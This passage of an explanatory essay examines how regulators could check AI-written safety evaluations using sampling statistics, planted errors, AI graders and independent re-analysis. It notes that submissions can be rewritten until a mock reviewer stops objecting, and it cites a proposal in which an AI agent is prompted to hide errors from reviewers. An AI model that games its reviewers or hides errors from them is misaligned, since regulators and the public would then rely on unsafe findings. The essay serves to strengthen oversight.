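Training for approval matters less if the agency uses a general-purpose model that never learned from its reviewers, but it would matter more if the supplier retrained the model on findings those reviewers had accepted. Applicants could create the same pressure without any training. A company could have an AI system rewrite its submission until a mock reviewer stopped objecting, and the remaining faults would be the ones the mock reviewer missed.

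Arguments that no human can follow are less of a threat, at least for now, because a regulator can reject them. If nobody at the agency understands an argument that the coating is safe, the agency can ask for an ordinary test and keep the coating off the market until it gets one. Developers of AI systems far more capable than people may not have such a test to ask for.

The biggest difference is that regulators can sometimes correct a mistake and try again. Bowkis and colleagues think most fields correct their mistakes through repeated attempts. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Repetition works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment research,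 an error in a safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous AI system before anyone found the error.

Most regulators fall between physics and alignment research in how soon mistakes are found. If a newly approved medical device breaks within weeks, complaints and a recall may expose the mistake. The coating and the reactor are closer to alignment research, because the correction may come only after serious harm.

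Appeals help in only some cases. A company has a reason to appeal when the agency wrongly refuses its product, and it often has the expertise to explain what went wrong. It has no reason to appeal a wrongful approval, and its customers don't know there is anything to complain about. Errors in applicants' favour may therefore go uncorrected for longer than errors against them. Appeals work better in courts, since nearly every judgment has a loser, but appeal courts often don't re-examine the lower court's findings of fact.

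A recall also corrects only the product that failed. If the same AI system made the same mistake in twenty evaluations, the agency has to trace the failure to the faulty step and then recheck the other nineteen. That requires a record of how the system reached each finding.

### Human reviewers share mistakes too

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains undetected errors. Whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or pursued fruitless ones for years. Humans made the minor errors that Axiom Math reported in published mathematics papers. Human authors also write for approval, and a consultant who knows which arguments a regulator accepts will use them again.

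The ten rat studies could therefore go wrong in the same way without any AI. If every toxicologist learned from the same textbooks that rats were a good model, human authors and reviewers would share the assumption. An AI-written evaluation with hidden errors might still be better than the one it replaced. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-generated research could contain more errors after review than human research, and they do not measure the difference.

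Human and AI mistakes may be spread differently, though. Suppose twenty toxicologists each write one evaluation, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding a certain test. On average, one evaluation will be wrong, and it may stand out from the other nineteen. If one AI system writes all twenty, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it misunderstands the test in every one and otherwise it makes no mistake, the average is still one. But when the evaluations are wrong, they all agree with one another, so nothing stands out. However, somebody who finds the mistake in one evaluation will know to look for it in the rest.

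An agency that still has competent staff could measure whether its reviewers miss AI errors more often than human ones. It could give them human-written and AI-written evaluations of similar products, without saying which was which, and compare how many of the known errors they found in each. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harsher exercise for alignment research, in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The errors the second team missed would reveal its blind spots.

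## What can checking a sample establish?

One reviewer would need more than six years to check all 10,000 findings in the coating evaluation, but could check 300 of them in a little over two months. The result can support a conclusion about the other 9,700 if the agency picks the 300 at random, so that every finding has the same chance of being picked. The first 300 findings, or the 300 that look easiest, might differ from the rest.

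Suppose for now that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If a share *p* of the findings is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen findings are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The reviewer's chance of catching at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Wrong findings among the 10,000 | Chance of meeting one in 50 checks | In 300 checks | In 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 26% | 63% |
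| 50 | 22% | 78% | 99% |
| 100 | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |

(The formula slightly understates the chances for large samples, because a reviewer never draws the same finding twice.)

If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 300 findings, the rest may still contain some. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the error rate and *n* the sample size, gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n*, known as the rule of three. For 300 clean findings the limit is 1 per cent, so the evaluation could still contain up to about 100 errors. Lowering the limit to about 10 errors would require some 3,000 clean findings.

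Over many uses, the method will set the limit too low no more than about one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the evaluation has fewer than 100 errors, because that chance also depends on how reliable the AI system was to begin with.

The total number of findings hardly affects how large a sample is needed. *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), an auditing standard from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, describes the effect of a larger population on sample size as negligible. A sample of 300 from a million findings, with no errors in it, would still give an upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate, but that would allow up to 10,000 errors.

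When a sample contains errors, auditors use them to estimate the total error in the whole set. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, gives an example. An auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 in overstatements and projects $60,000 for all 1,000. By the same reasoning, 6 errors in a sample of 300 findings suggest about 200 in the whole evaluation, and correcting only those 6 would leave about 194.

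### When the checker misses errors

These figures are too optimistic if the reviewer sometimes reads a wrong finding and approves it. If the reviewer catches a fraction *s* of the wrong findings they read, the chance that any one check reveals an error is *p* × *s*, and the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors found becomes about 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*).

| Detection rate | Errors that could remain after 300 clean checks |
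|---|---|
| 100% | about 100 |
| 50% | about 200 |
| 20% | about 500 |
| 10% | about 1,000 |

A reviewer who detects no errors would report a clean sample whatever the evaluation contained, so a clean sample shows very little if the agency doesn't know the reviewer's detection rate. Not knowing that rate is the main difficulty for an agency whose staff could not have done the work. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment became more confident in wrong answers after researching them, so their approval of 300 findings would be weak evidence.

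Auditors call the risk that a sample differs from the whole *sampling risk*. They call the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason *nonsampling risk*, and the PCAOB's examples include an auditor who fails to recognise a mistake in a document they have examined. Checking more items reduces sampling risk but does not make a reviewer better at recognising errors. A reviewer who detects 10 per cent of errors would still miss nine in ten after reading all 10,000 findings.

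The PCAOB says that good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. (It has adopted amendments to that paragraph, which take effect on 15 December 2026.) Such a reduction is reasonable to expect of an accounting firm, where the supervisor can usually do the junior's work, but much less so of an agency where the supervisor can't do the work either.

Under the FRC's audit standard, auditors who can't carry out their check on an item, or a suitable alternative, must treat the item as wrong. If the agency followed this rule and reviewers could not judge 60 of the 300 findings, it would count all 60 as errors and project about 2,000 errors across the evaluation. The true number would probably be much lower, but the rule would stop the agency from counting findings as free of errors when reviewers couldn't judge them.

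The PCAOB also warns auditors that they can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales might start from shipping documents instead. Similarly, no sample of the 10,000 findings would include the missing compound that forms when the coating overheats. The agency could draw its sample from the factory's purchasing records and the laboratory's raw measurements, then check whether the evaluation has a finding for each substance. That would reveal an omitted substance only if somebody had bought or measured it.

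### Planting errors to see who notices

An agency can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in the material. Airports do something similar with software that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of some passengers' bags and records whether security officers notice. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that real threats are so rare that officers otherwise get little feedback, and that people tend to miss things they rarely see. At many airports, officers who catch too few of the planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

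Officers at the airport in the study caught 88 per cent of the planted threats. But some planted threats are unlike real ones. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images and judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Officers also described a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Among images of bags, these problems were less common when the threat was harder to see.

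If officers caught every unrealistic threat, their detection rate for the realistic ones would be (0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66, or about 82 per cent. The overall rate would then overstate how well they detect the threats that matter.

Quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center send mock cases disguised as real ones to several departments, from toxicology to fingerprints, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). For the firearms department, they fire guns themselves, mark the bullets with ultraviolet ink that examiners can't see, and package everything as the police would. The disguise is meant to keep examiners from knowing they are being tested, because they might take more care than usual if they knew.

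*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 mock firearms cases. Examiners never matched items from different guns, and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun. However, they called 106 of the 143 comparisons between different guns and 119 of the 386 comparisons from the same gun inconclusive. The laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer when the evidence is too poor for a firm one, and it had deliberately included difficult items.

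By the rule of three, finding no false matches in 143 comparisons means the false-match rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. The real upper limit is higher because many comparisons came from the same case and so were not independent. Two examiners agreed on every conclusion, so the results measure the laboratory's procedure rather than the skill of any one person.

If the agency plants 40 errors among findings it has already settled and its reviewer catches 28, the detection rate is 70 per cent. A clean sample of 300 other findings would then be consistent with up to about 140 errors. The detection rate is a rough estimate because only 40 errors were planted. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 55 per cent, which would raise the limit to about 180 errors. The agency would need to mix the planted errors into ordinary work, keep the list from reviewers, and remove the errors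 before anybody relied on the document.

Seeded errors overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch when they are easier to notice than real ones. A clerk can move a decimal point, but only someone who understands toxicology can plant an unsuitable method that looks plausible. An agency without that expertise will tend to plant the mistakes its staff already know how to find. If reviewers caught 95 per cent of the planted errors but only 10 per cent of the real ones, the agency would conclude from a clean sample that there could be up to about 105 errors, when the correct limit was 1,000.

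Measuring the detection rate for each kind of error separately helps, because a reviewer might notice nearly every invented source and hardly any unsuitable methods. An average of the two rates would be useful only if the planted errors came in the same proportions as the real ones, and nobody knows the real proportions. Mistakes that old reviews missed and that came to light years later may be better to plant than any that staff could invent, though they exclude errors that nobody has ever noticed. An AI system could write subtler errors, but a specialist would still have to confirm that they were wrong.

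### Comparing what two reviewers find

Two reviewers who check the same findings separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the 30 errors the first reviewer found, which suggests a detection rate of 40 per cent. If the 20 errors the second reviewer found are 40 per cent of the total, the total is about 50. Together the reviewers found 38 different errors (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 remain unfound.

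Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The method works without anyone knowing the right answers in advance, but only if the reviewers work independently, each error is about as easy to find as any other, and everything they report really is an error.

If one reviewer sees the other's notes, the overlap may rise from 12 to 18. The estimated total then falls to about 33, and since the reviewers have found 32 errors between them, only one seems to be missing. The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer is good at calculations and the other at sources, they may find only three of the same errors, and the estimate rises to 200.

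The most serious failure involves errors that neither reviewer could recognise. Suppose the findings also contain 50 errors in a kind of liver analysis that nobody on staff understands. The reviewers would still find 30 and 20, with 12 in common, and would still estimate a total of 50 when there were 100. Neither kind of measurement can estimate how many errors lie beyond the reviewers' understanding, so a low estimate of unfound errors from staff with the same training offers little reassurance. A high estimate is more useful because it gives the agency a clear reason to stop relying on the review.

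### One decisive finding among 10,000

Sampling works best on many similar items when no single mistake is disastrous. If the evaluation contains 4,000 routine calculations of how much of a substance people swallow, the agency can use an estimated error rate to judge them as a group. But if approval depends on one finding about liver damage, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including it.

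A sample is also a poor way to examine how findings fit together. A random sample of 300 would include, on average, about one of the forty findings that rest on the same measurement, so a reviewer would not see that they share it.

Auditors deal with the most important items separately. Under the PCAOB's standard, they examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one large enough to make the accounts misleading by itself, and sample only the others. They can also divide the others into groups, a method called *stratification*. In the FRC's example, 20 per cent of the items make up 90 per cent of the value of an account, so the auditor may sample those items separately, but the result applies only to that group.

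The agency could group its findings by how much harm an error would cause. Suppose it has time for 600 checks and finds no errors.

| Harm if the finding is wrong | Findings | Checked | Errors that could remain, with perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1,800 | 300 | about 18 |
| Minor | 8,000 | 100 | about 240 |

If a random sample of 600 from the whole evaluation contained no errors, the evaluation could contain up to about 50, far fewer than this design allows. But the sample would include only about 12 of the 200 most important findings, so some of the 50 errors could be among the other 188. The grouped sample is therefore better for a safety decision.

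Another method makes each finding's chance of selection proportional to the harm it could do. Auditors do this with money by sampling individual pounds, so an invoice for £50,000 is fifty times as likely to be selected as one for £1,000. Both methods depend on someone correctly judging how much each finding matters. If the AI system sorts the findings itself, it could put the decisive one in the minor group.

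A reviewer should also ask why a sampled finding was wrong. The FRC suggests that when several errors share a feature, auditors may check every item with that feature. It lets them dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare cases and with a high degree of certainty. This guidance is useful with AI, which can repeat the same mistake many times. If a sampled finding used an adult's weight to calculate an infant's exposure, the agency should check every calculation for infants.

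An AI system's stated confidence in its answers can help to divide up a sample, even when that confidence is exaggerated. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to about 8,000 exam-style questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated thousands of audits of 200 answers each. The model's true accuracy was 80.5 per cent. The estimates were typically off by about 2.5 percentage points when the audits sampled each group in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from every group.

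A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping helped only a little. The more practical lesson is to avoid checking only the AI system's low-confidence answers, since that would miss its high-confidence errors.

### Having an AI system grade everything

The agency might prefer to have another AI system, called an *autograder* or "LLM-as-a-judge", grade all 10,000 findings. The agency would then not need to sample, but it would still have to know the grader's detection rate.

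A grader's raw score can be far from the true share of correct findings. Suppose a grader accepts 95 per cent of correct findings and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If it accepts 80 per cent of 10,000 findings, the share that are correct is (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40), or about 73 per cent. The grader rejected 2,000 findings, but about 2,700 are wrong. If it accepts half of wrong findings instead of 40 per cent, the estimate of wrong findings rises to about 3,300.

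*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the two acceptance rates from a smaller set of answers marked by both people and the grader. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses such a set to adjust the pass mark instead. Suppose the agency will tolerate errors in 2 per cent of findings, and its grader flags 60 per cent of wrong findings and 5 per cent of correct ones. If 200 of 10,000 findings were wrong, the grader would flag 120 wrong findings and 490 correct ones, or 6.1 per cent of the total. The agency should therefore compare the share of flagged findings with 6.1 per cent, not 2 per cent.

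People still have to mark the smaller set, and this can take more work than checking the findings directly. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers on two sets of questions, which made 56 pairs of grader and graded model on each set. They calculated how many human-marked answers it would take to estimate accuracy equally well with and without the grader. The grader reduced the human marking in only 6 of the 56 pairs on the text questions, and in none on the questions that included images. These calculations favored the graders, because they left out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test them on.

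Graders can look accurate without being useful. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken about four times as much human marking as checking a random sample. GPT-5.5 was right about 81 per cent of the time, so a grader that approved every answer would also have scored about 81 per cent. A careless grader looks more accurate as the AI system it grades improves.

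Graders also have preferences unrelated to correctness. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* reports that they tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, and can favour longer answers or particular styles. The institute therefore recommends testing a grader on the specific task it will do. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical model that estimates the grader's bias while answering the researchers' main question. A grader's measured error rates may not hold for a new AI system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that researchers can reuse those rates only if they stay the same, and a new system may make mistakes that are harder for the grader to spot.

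Graders are often tested on how closely they agree with people. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) note in *Judge Reliability Harness* that graders can come close to human levels of agreement on open-ended answers. But agreement is evidence of accuracy only when the people are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 findings are wrong, and the agency's staff notice 50 of them. A grader that flags the same 50 will appear to catch every error, though it misses half of them. An agency that could not judge the findings itself could not tell this grader from a better one.

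### Who knows the right answer?

All these methods need a source of correct answers. Outside specialists are the obvious choice when an agency lacks the expertise but other people have it. If a toxicologist charged $200 an hour and spent three hours on each finding, checking 300 findings would cost $180,000, while checking all 10,000 would cost $6 million.

A small sample can be more informative than a large one if a more competent person checks it. If a specialist who detects 90 per cent of errors finds nothing wrong in 60 findings, there may be about 560 errors in the evaluation. If a staff member who detects 10 per cent finds nothing wrong in 300, there may be 1,000. An agency with a limited budget should therefore pay for more competent checkers before larger samples.

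Specialists could also mark the same sample separately to measure what share of errors the agency's own staff detect. But if only 1 per cent of findings are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three errors, too few to measure that share. Seeded errors are therefore hard to avoid when real ones are rare. They may be too easy to spot, but specialists could design harder ones.

Some outside specialists may work for the companies the agency regulates, as many former NRC staff now do. They may also rely on the same assumption as the AI system, such as that rats break down a substance the same way people do. The agency should test them with planted errors too, rather than assume that they catch everything.

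Physical tests are less likely to depend on the AI system's assumptions. A laboratory could use the hot-oil test to check the findings on migration into food. It could also take Houston's approach and prepare food samples containing a known amount of the substance, to see whether the AI system calculates the right figure from the measurements. But tests are slow and expensive, and some findings, such as those on long-term liver disease, can't practically be tested. If the agency dropped such findings from its sample, the result would apply only to the findings it could test.

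Auditors sometimes use *re-performance*, which means repeating a company's calculation or check instead of reading the record of it. The international board that sets auditing standards is taking comments until 15 December 2026 on stricter rules for evidence (IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*). According to the Australian standard-setter's summary (AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026), auditors would have to evaluate how reliable information is, whereas now they only have to consider it. They would also have to avoid favouring evidence that supports what they already believe.

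An agency could adopt both of these rules for the findings it samples and have reviewers redo the work from the raw data. However, redoing it usually requires someone who can do the work. When no specialist or test can supply the right answer for a sampled finding, the closest substitute may be a second answer reached by a separate method.

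## Does it help to have the work redone independently?

A reviewer who can't judge a finding can still compare it with a second analyst's answer to the same question. The value of that comparison depends on how much of the original work the second analyst repeats.

The weakest form of re-derivation is *re-running* the original program on the original data. In *re-coding*, somebody who hasn't seen the program writes a new one from the same written method. In *re-analysis*, somebody starts from the raw data, such as individual measurements or patient records, and chooses their own method.

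The coating evaluation puts an adult's daily intake at 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but its own inputs give 0.001. Re-running the program would reveal the error if somebody had miscopied a correct result. But if the program divides by 600 instead of 60, re-running it would produce 0.0001 again, and someone would have to write new code to find the mistake.

| Kind of error | Re-running | Re-coding | Re-analysis |
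|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | No. The invented figures go in again. | No, for the same reason. | Yes. No laboratory has the raw data. |
| Wrong calculation | Only a copying slip | Usually | Usually |
| Unsuitable method | No | No. The new code follows the same method. | Possibly, if the analyst picks a better method |
| Omission | No | No | Only if the raw data contain a trace of the compound |
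| Bad judgement of weight | No | No | Possibly, if the analyst weighs the evidence afresh |

Re-analysis can't supply measurements that nobody made. The laboratory tested the coating in water, so its raw data contain nothing about oil. An analyst could still use the substance's chemistry to estimate how readily it dissolves in oil. If the estimate were 0.4 milligrams per kilogram of food, against 0.02 in the evaluation, the twentyfold difference would be a good reason to order a test with oil.

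### How regulators redo the work

The FDA has long redone drug companies' analyses. According to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived page from an FDA handbook, readers should expect reviewers to redo or extend the company's analyses. For example, a reviewer who disagrees with the company about which patients to count may analyse the drug's effectiveness again using a different group.

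Such choices can change the result even when the arithmetic is correct. The medical researcher Steven Woloshin gives the handling of missing data as an example in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Comparing ClinicalTrials.gov and FDA review for accuracy and completeness* (2016). Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. On the drug, 50 improve and 20 drop out. On the placebo, 45 improve and 5 drop out. If the analyst ignores the dropouts, the improvement rates are 63 per cent on the drug and 47 per cent on the placebo. If the analyst counts them as failures, the rates are 50 and 45 per cent. Re-coding the company's method would reproduce whichever figures the company had chosen.

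The FDA's review of Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how a different method can reveal a problem that rechecking the original calculations would miss. The manufacturer, Sarepta, had compared treated patients with *external controls*, patients from outside its trial. According to Citeline's *Sarepta’s External Controls Analysis Weakened By Elevidys Placebo Data Comparison*, an FDA statistician compared those controls with the placebo group from the therapy's only randomised trial. The placebo patients did better, although neither group had received the therapy. The external controls were probably doing worse for some other reason, so a comparison with them would make any treatment look more effective than it was.

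Researchers quoted by RAPS describe a pattern in which major trials achieve their main goals, but the FDA's analysis of the primary data then reveals serious risks or flaws. They conclude that journals' peer review is not strict enough for complex raw data. Journal reviewers usually don't have those data, so they couldn't reanalyze them even if they had time.

Many regulators don't have the data either. The FDA is unusual in requiring raw data, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not routinely do (RAPS, 2022). According to the EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies have instead sent it summaries, or patient records as PDF listings, which hinder analysis. The EMA began a pilot in July 2022 to analyse the data itself. According to interim results it presented, European regulators would need more people skilled in statistical programming, modelling and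 biostatistics.

The NRC's equivalent is the confirmatory calculation, in which the agency models a reactor separately and compares its results with the applicant's. Some of the models come from national laboratories. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told Cowboy State Daily, a Wyoming news outlet, that he had spent four years building the reference models the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's Natrium reactor. A separate model can expose a mistake in TerraPower's model, but not an error in a measurement that both models used, such as how well the fuel conducts heat.

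Both sides of the Natrium review already use AI. Bill Gates, TerraPower's founder, said the company uses it to check plans and designs and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits. Harter uses it daily and says it speeds up drafting regulatory and safety documents. Neither man described using AI for the calculations that the NRC compares.

If AI performed second analyses, an agency could run far more of them. It could have AI re-code all 4,000 routine intake calculations, which its staff would never have time to do. Re-analysis is harder to delegate to AI. The FDA statistician contributed to the Elevidys review by thinking of a comparison that Sarepta had not offered. An AI system might think of one too, but somebody at the agency would have to recognise that it was fair.

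Laura de Sousa Oliveira of the University of Wyoming is taking a more cautious approach in a project on how heat moves through nuclear fuel. Her team's language model will link established simulation programs and move data between them rather than generate new methods. The physics therefore doesn't depend on what the model has learned, though the model could still set up a simulation wrongly. Her group also tests its AI tools on calculations that students have already done by hand, which is possible only because the students learned how.

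### When two wrong answers match

A second analysis exposes an error only if the second analyst doesn't make it too. Suppose two AI systems each get 10 per cent of the 10,000 findings wrong. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, both are wrong on about 1 per cent of findings. If the second system instead repeats 60 per cent of the first system's mistakes, both give the same wrong answer on 6 per cent of findings, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal those errors.

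| Findings out of 10,000 | Independent errors | 60 per cent of mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems right | 8,100 | 8,600 |
| Only one system wrong | 1,800 | 800 |
| Both systems wrong | 100 | 600 |
| Original system's errors that the comparison exposes | at least 900 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |

An agency that doesn't know the right answers sees only the number of disagreements. It would see at least 1,800 disagreements with independent errors and 800 with repeated ones. It might well take the smaller number as good news, although disagreements become rarer when systems become more alike as well as when they become more accurate.

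Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program, the versions ran side by side, and the majority answer was used. The scheme relied on the programs failing independently. Some early experiments assumed this and counted two programs as correct whenever their answers agreed, which would have hidden any mistake that both programs made.

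In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar readings whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran every version on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

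The students' programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

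Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The shared faults turned up at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several.

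Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the mistakes only one person makes and leave the misconceptions many people share. If so, two carefully checked analyses will have fewer errors than two careless ones, but a larger share of the remaining errors will match, which should worry an agency.

Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalising from their result. It came from one problem and from programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they thought N-version programming might still be worth using. Some of its supporters criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

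*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The agents worked from the original specification, using 23 models from five suppliers and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screening. Two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Programs from different suppliers, and in different languages, often failed on exactly the same cases.

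Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much bigger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5. Ron and colleagues trace some other failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. Knight and Leveson had not blamed their specification for any shared fault, but an agency that gives two systems the same vague instructions should still expect them to misread the instructions in the same way.

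When Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio of the 48 programs, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. But one bad program accounted for over half of all the single-program failures, and its two partners in a trio could outvote it. Some trios still failed 419 times, presumably because at least two members made the same mistake, which a majority vote can't correct.

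### Do language models share their mistakes?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much voting helps when programs may not fail independently. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages and kept those that passed three basic tests. On average, 88 per cent of these programs were fully correct. Voting among five programs raised that to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain.

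Changing the model helped most, changing the programming language helped little, and asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Even so, the best pair of models reached 97 per cent, while the stronger of the two reached 98 alone. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, which are the cases a safety reviewer would most want checked.

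Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. An agency that compared only the final answers of two systems could therefore mistake one shared misconception for two unrelated errors.

Errors show similar overlap in question-answering. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering another set of 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent at random.

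Even unrelated people would choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the same measure as the 60 per cent in the worked example. If the checking system is wrong on half of the questions the original system got wrong, and picks the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of that half, it repeats 30 per cent of the original system's errors.

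Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, gave the same wrong answer more often. But two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. An agency that buys from two suppliers may therefore get much the same system from both.

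More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two independent systems that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.81 + 0.01). In the worked example with repeated mistakes, the figure is 92 per cent. That is 10 points higher, out of a possible 18, so the similarity is about 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes each model's confidence into account.

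These studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, and their questions had fixed options, unlike a safety evaluation, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The direction of the trend is still worrying, because an agency would naturally choose the most accurate systems it could get.

### Can one model mark another's answers?

Shared mistakes also distort the scores that an autograder gives. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. Their actual accuracy, measured on a multiple-choice version of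 the questions, was 41 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and 51 per cent for the Llama model.

Kim and colleagues explain that a marker accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake, and rejects a correct answer when it is wrong and the other model is right. Weaker models therefore score too high and stronger ones too low.

Having the second model answer the question itself seems to work better. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared several warning signs of a wrong answer, using pairs of small models, some from the same family and some from different ones. Each sign was scored by the chance that it would be stronger for a wrong answer than for a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

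Their own method measured how unlikely the second model found the first model's wording. On multiple-choice questions this scored 0.73, against 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. It takes little computation because the second model only has to read the answer. In a related comparison, asking the second model whether the answer was correct scored 0.52, barely better than chance. Having it answer the question afresh and checking whether the two answers matched scored 0.76, and this method reached 0.90 on school mathematics problems. An agency should therefore keep the original finding from the checking system until that system has produced its own.

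The second model's surprise fails as a warning sign when the two models have much the same gaps in their knowledge. For one pair with almost equal accuracy on trivia questions, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the answering model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. A stronger second model helped on trivia, but on the multiple-choice questions a model of similar ability from another family did as well as a much stronger one.

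In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Arihant Jain compared checkers on 86 harder problems from an American mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini tried each problem eight times. At least one attempt was right on 54.7 per cent of the problems, but when the model chose among its own attempts, it picked a right one on only 41.9 per cent. When a stronger model from another family chose instead, that figure rose by 3.5 points, and with a weaker model it fell by 2.3 points. These differences amount to three problems and two problems, so the result is only suggestive.

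A checking system should be at least as capable as the original, but capable systems tend to share more mistakes. An agency would therefore have to measure which system works best for a given job, and it can do that on cases its staff have already settled. Suppose the original system gets 50 of 500 such cases wrong, and the checking system gives the same wrong answer on 20 of the 50. Comparing their answers exposes the other 30 errors, or 60 per cent. Because this estimate rests on only 50 errors, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 45 and 75 per cent.

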